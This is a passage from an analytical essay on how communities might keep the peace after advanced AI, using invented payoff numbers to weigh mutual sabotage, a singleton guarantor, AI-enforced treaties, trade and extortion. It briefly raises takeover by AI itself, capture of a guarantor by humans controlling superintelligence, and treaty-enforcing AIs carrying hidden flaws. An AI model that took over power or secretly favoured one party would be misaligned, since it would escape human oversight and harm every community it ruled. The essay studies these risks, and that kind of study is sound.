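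The one addition that helps is a danger both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting terrorists get hold of it. Root finds that this could make cooperation possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then always gets 1 more point by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Now suppose that any sabotage also creates a danger that takes 2 points from both sides. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2 points, while cooperating yields 3, so a country that expects cooperation will cooperate. But a country that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too (−1 instead of −2), so peace is possible but not certain. Fearon thinks two states in this position could easily settle on the better outcome by talking, but that would be harder for a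 hundred communities.

One side might choose open war instead of sabotage. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack, mainly because of the commitment problem.

Most small communities could not sabotage a superpower's data centers. They would benefit if the great powers stopped one another from dominating the world, but nothing in the sabotage scheme would stop a great power from taking a small neighbor by ordinary means. Small communities can still deter attackers in an older way, by showing that they are hard to subdue. Fearon notes that a small group may fight a war it expects to lose for this reason, as the Finns and the Chechens did. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes extending the sabotage scheme and draws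 on earlier plans for centralized international control, which again raises the question of who would guarantee the peace.

### A guard with one job

Bostrom's singleton could be that guarantor. It could take the form of a world government, a dominant AI system, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. If its remit were narrow, it would stop communities from attacking one another and leave nearly everything else to them, much like Alexander's UniGov.

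In the valley, the rising community can gain up to 3.7 by breaking the 60–40 deal, so a penalty that is certain to be imposed must exceed 3.7 to deter it. If the community thinks the guarantor has only an even chance of acting, the penalty must exceed 7.4, which is more than four-fifths of everything left to divide. A guarantor that seems hesitant therefore has to threaten a much harsher penalty than one that seems reliable.

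A reliable singleton would have a great advantage over Patchwork and mutual sabotage. It could restrain a community that doesn't care about profit, doesn't fear retaliation and values power for its own sake. The other communities could safely give up most of their weapons without having to trust one another.

The communities would have to trust the singleton, though, and it has a commitment problem of its own. Its founders can promise that it will only keep the peace, but it can ignore that promise once the communities have handed over their weapons. Trying to set up a singleton could also start a war, because the handover would shift power suddenly, and a strong community that foresees the result may fight to prevent it, as the declining community does in the valley.

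The best time to agree is before anyone knows who will be strong. If the two communities in the valley thought each was equally likely to rise, each would expect 4.9 from war and 5 from the enforced split, so both would want the guarantor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to improve very quickly.

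### Treaties that AI systems enforce

A machine that could not seek more power than its instructions gave it might solve the singleton's commitment problem. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make very durable institutions possible. Human institutions change as their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but AI systems could preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years.

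Comparing copies of a treaty, as Shulman suggested for machines' goals, would prevent most accidental changes. If a single copy has a one-in-a-million chance of damage each year, it will probably be damaged within a million years. With three copies, a damaged one can be repaired from the other two. The chance that two are damaged in the same year is about three in a trillion, or three in a million over the million years.

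Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also predicts that superintelligent AI will make "iron-clad contracts" possible between parties that don't trust each other. In the valley, the two communities would build the enforcer together in the first period, instruct it to uphold the 60–40 split and give it enough force to do so. The rising community couldn't change those instructions later, whatever its motives.

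This works only if both communities can verify the enforcer they have built. Either might hide a flaw that makes the enforcer favor its side in a crisis, and the less advanced community would be less likely to find such a flaw. Extra copies of the enforcer wouldn't help, because every copy would contain the same flaw.

The treaty may also contain mistakes. If the founders gave each person a vote in a common council and forgot about minds that can be copied, a community could copy its members until it had a majority, and the enforcer would have to protect it. Letting the communities amend the treaty would allow them to fix such mistakes, but it would also let anyone with enough votes turn the enforcer against everyone else.

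The enforcer also needs weapons. Without them, an AI system could announce that a community had broken the treaty but couldn't force it to comply, much like Britain with China over their treaty on Hong Kong. An AI system with enough weapons to stop the strongest community would be a singleton, and would carry all the risks of one if its makers had made a mistake.

### Trade and extortion

Communities would need less protection if they had less to fight about. Forethought argues that people with different values can often both get nearly everything they want. For example, most people might want a good ordinary life in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where. If the minority takes all the other galaxies, both groups can be almost completely satisfied. Such bargains work best between groups that care about different things. Two communities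 devoted to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a community that cares about forests.

Trade can greatly reduce the commitment problem. Suppose the valley contains farmland and a holy mountain. The rising community values the farmland at 0.9 per period and the mountain at 0.1, and its neighbor values them the other way around. If each takes the part it prefers, the rising community gets 8.1 from the last nine periods, compared with the 7.1 it could expect from war. It could still seize most of the mountain and dare its neighbor to fight, but a guarantor would have to outweigh a gain of only about 0.7 instead of 3.7.

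Threats can undo much of this. Suppose that two communities are dividing something worth 100 and that each will have 40 if the talks fail. They share the remaining 20 equally and get 50 each. Now suppose that one of them can threaten to destroy 30 of the other's 40 if the talks fail, though doing so would lose it 5 of its own. Failure would then leave them with 35 and 10. Sharing the remaining 55 equally gives the community that made the threat 62.5 and its victim 37.5, so the first gains 12.5 without carrying out the threat.

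Forethought gives the example of a person who extorts money from an animal lover by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. If people sometimes carried out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the benefit of trade, especially on moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Decent people may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to people who are more willing. Forethought has not studied the problem in depth. There is little public writing about it, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats will encourage people to make them.

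Trade between groups with different values also requires power to stay divided. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, many values will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. Yet somebody has to punish extortion, and anyone able to punish the strongest community for it will hold a great deal of power. Forethought doubts that communities would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that the system would last if they did.

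### Strong enough to stop the strongest

A guarantor able to stop the strongest community can also rule them all. If it did, people would lose the usual ways of escaping a bad government. Tyrannies have fallen because foreign armies defeated them, because soldiers refused to shoot, or because the ruler died and his heirs quarreled. People who couldn't overthrow a tyrant could sometimes flee. A guarantor that ruled all the communities would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have nowhere to go. If machines did its fighting, there would be no soldiers to refuse orders, and if AI systems ran it, its rulers might never die.

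Every faction would have good reason to try to capture such a guarantor, because whoever controlled it would have power over every community. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence among the main dangers, alongside a takeover by AI itself. Even if nobody captured the guarantor, it could do great harm if it was wrong about what counts as a threat. It would impose that mistake on everyone, and no independent community would remain to show that another way worked.

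Whether the communities could resist the guarantor depends on how unequal they are. Suppose their combined forces total 100 and the strongest community has *s*. The guarantor needs more than *s* to stop that community. But it might instead ally with that community and rule the rest, which have 100 − *s* between them. The rest can outmatch the two together only if the guarantor has less than 100 − 2*s*.

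| Strongest community's force | Guarantor needs more than | The rest can resist both if the guarantor has less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | They can't resist at all |

When the strongest community has more than a third of the total, no guarantor can be both strong enough to stop it and weak enough for the rest to resist. The table's assumption that the rest all unite is optimistic, since the six states facing Qin never stayed united for long. Better defensive technology would help, because a guarantor would then need less force to help a victim hold its border than to occupy dozens of hostile communities.

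To stay within these limits, a guarantor would have to keep every community below a third of the total. It would therefore have to police growth as well as invasion, the kind of control that troubled Carlsmith.

Dividing control of the guarantor might be safer than limiting its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, so that no single country controls them all. An archipelago could similarly give five communities a key each and let the guarantor's forces move only when three of them agree. The strongest community couldn't block action against itself unless it won over two other key-holders, and nobody could turn the forces on a small community without the agreement of three. But a rich enough community could try to bribe the key-holders it needed, as Qin bribed officials at the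 courts of its rivals.
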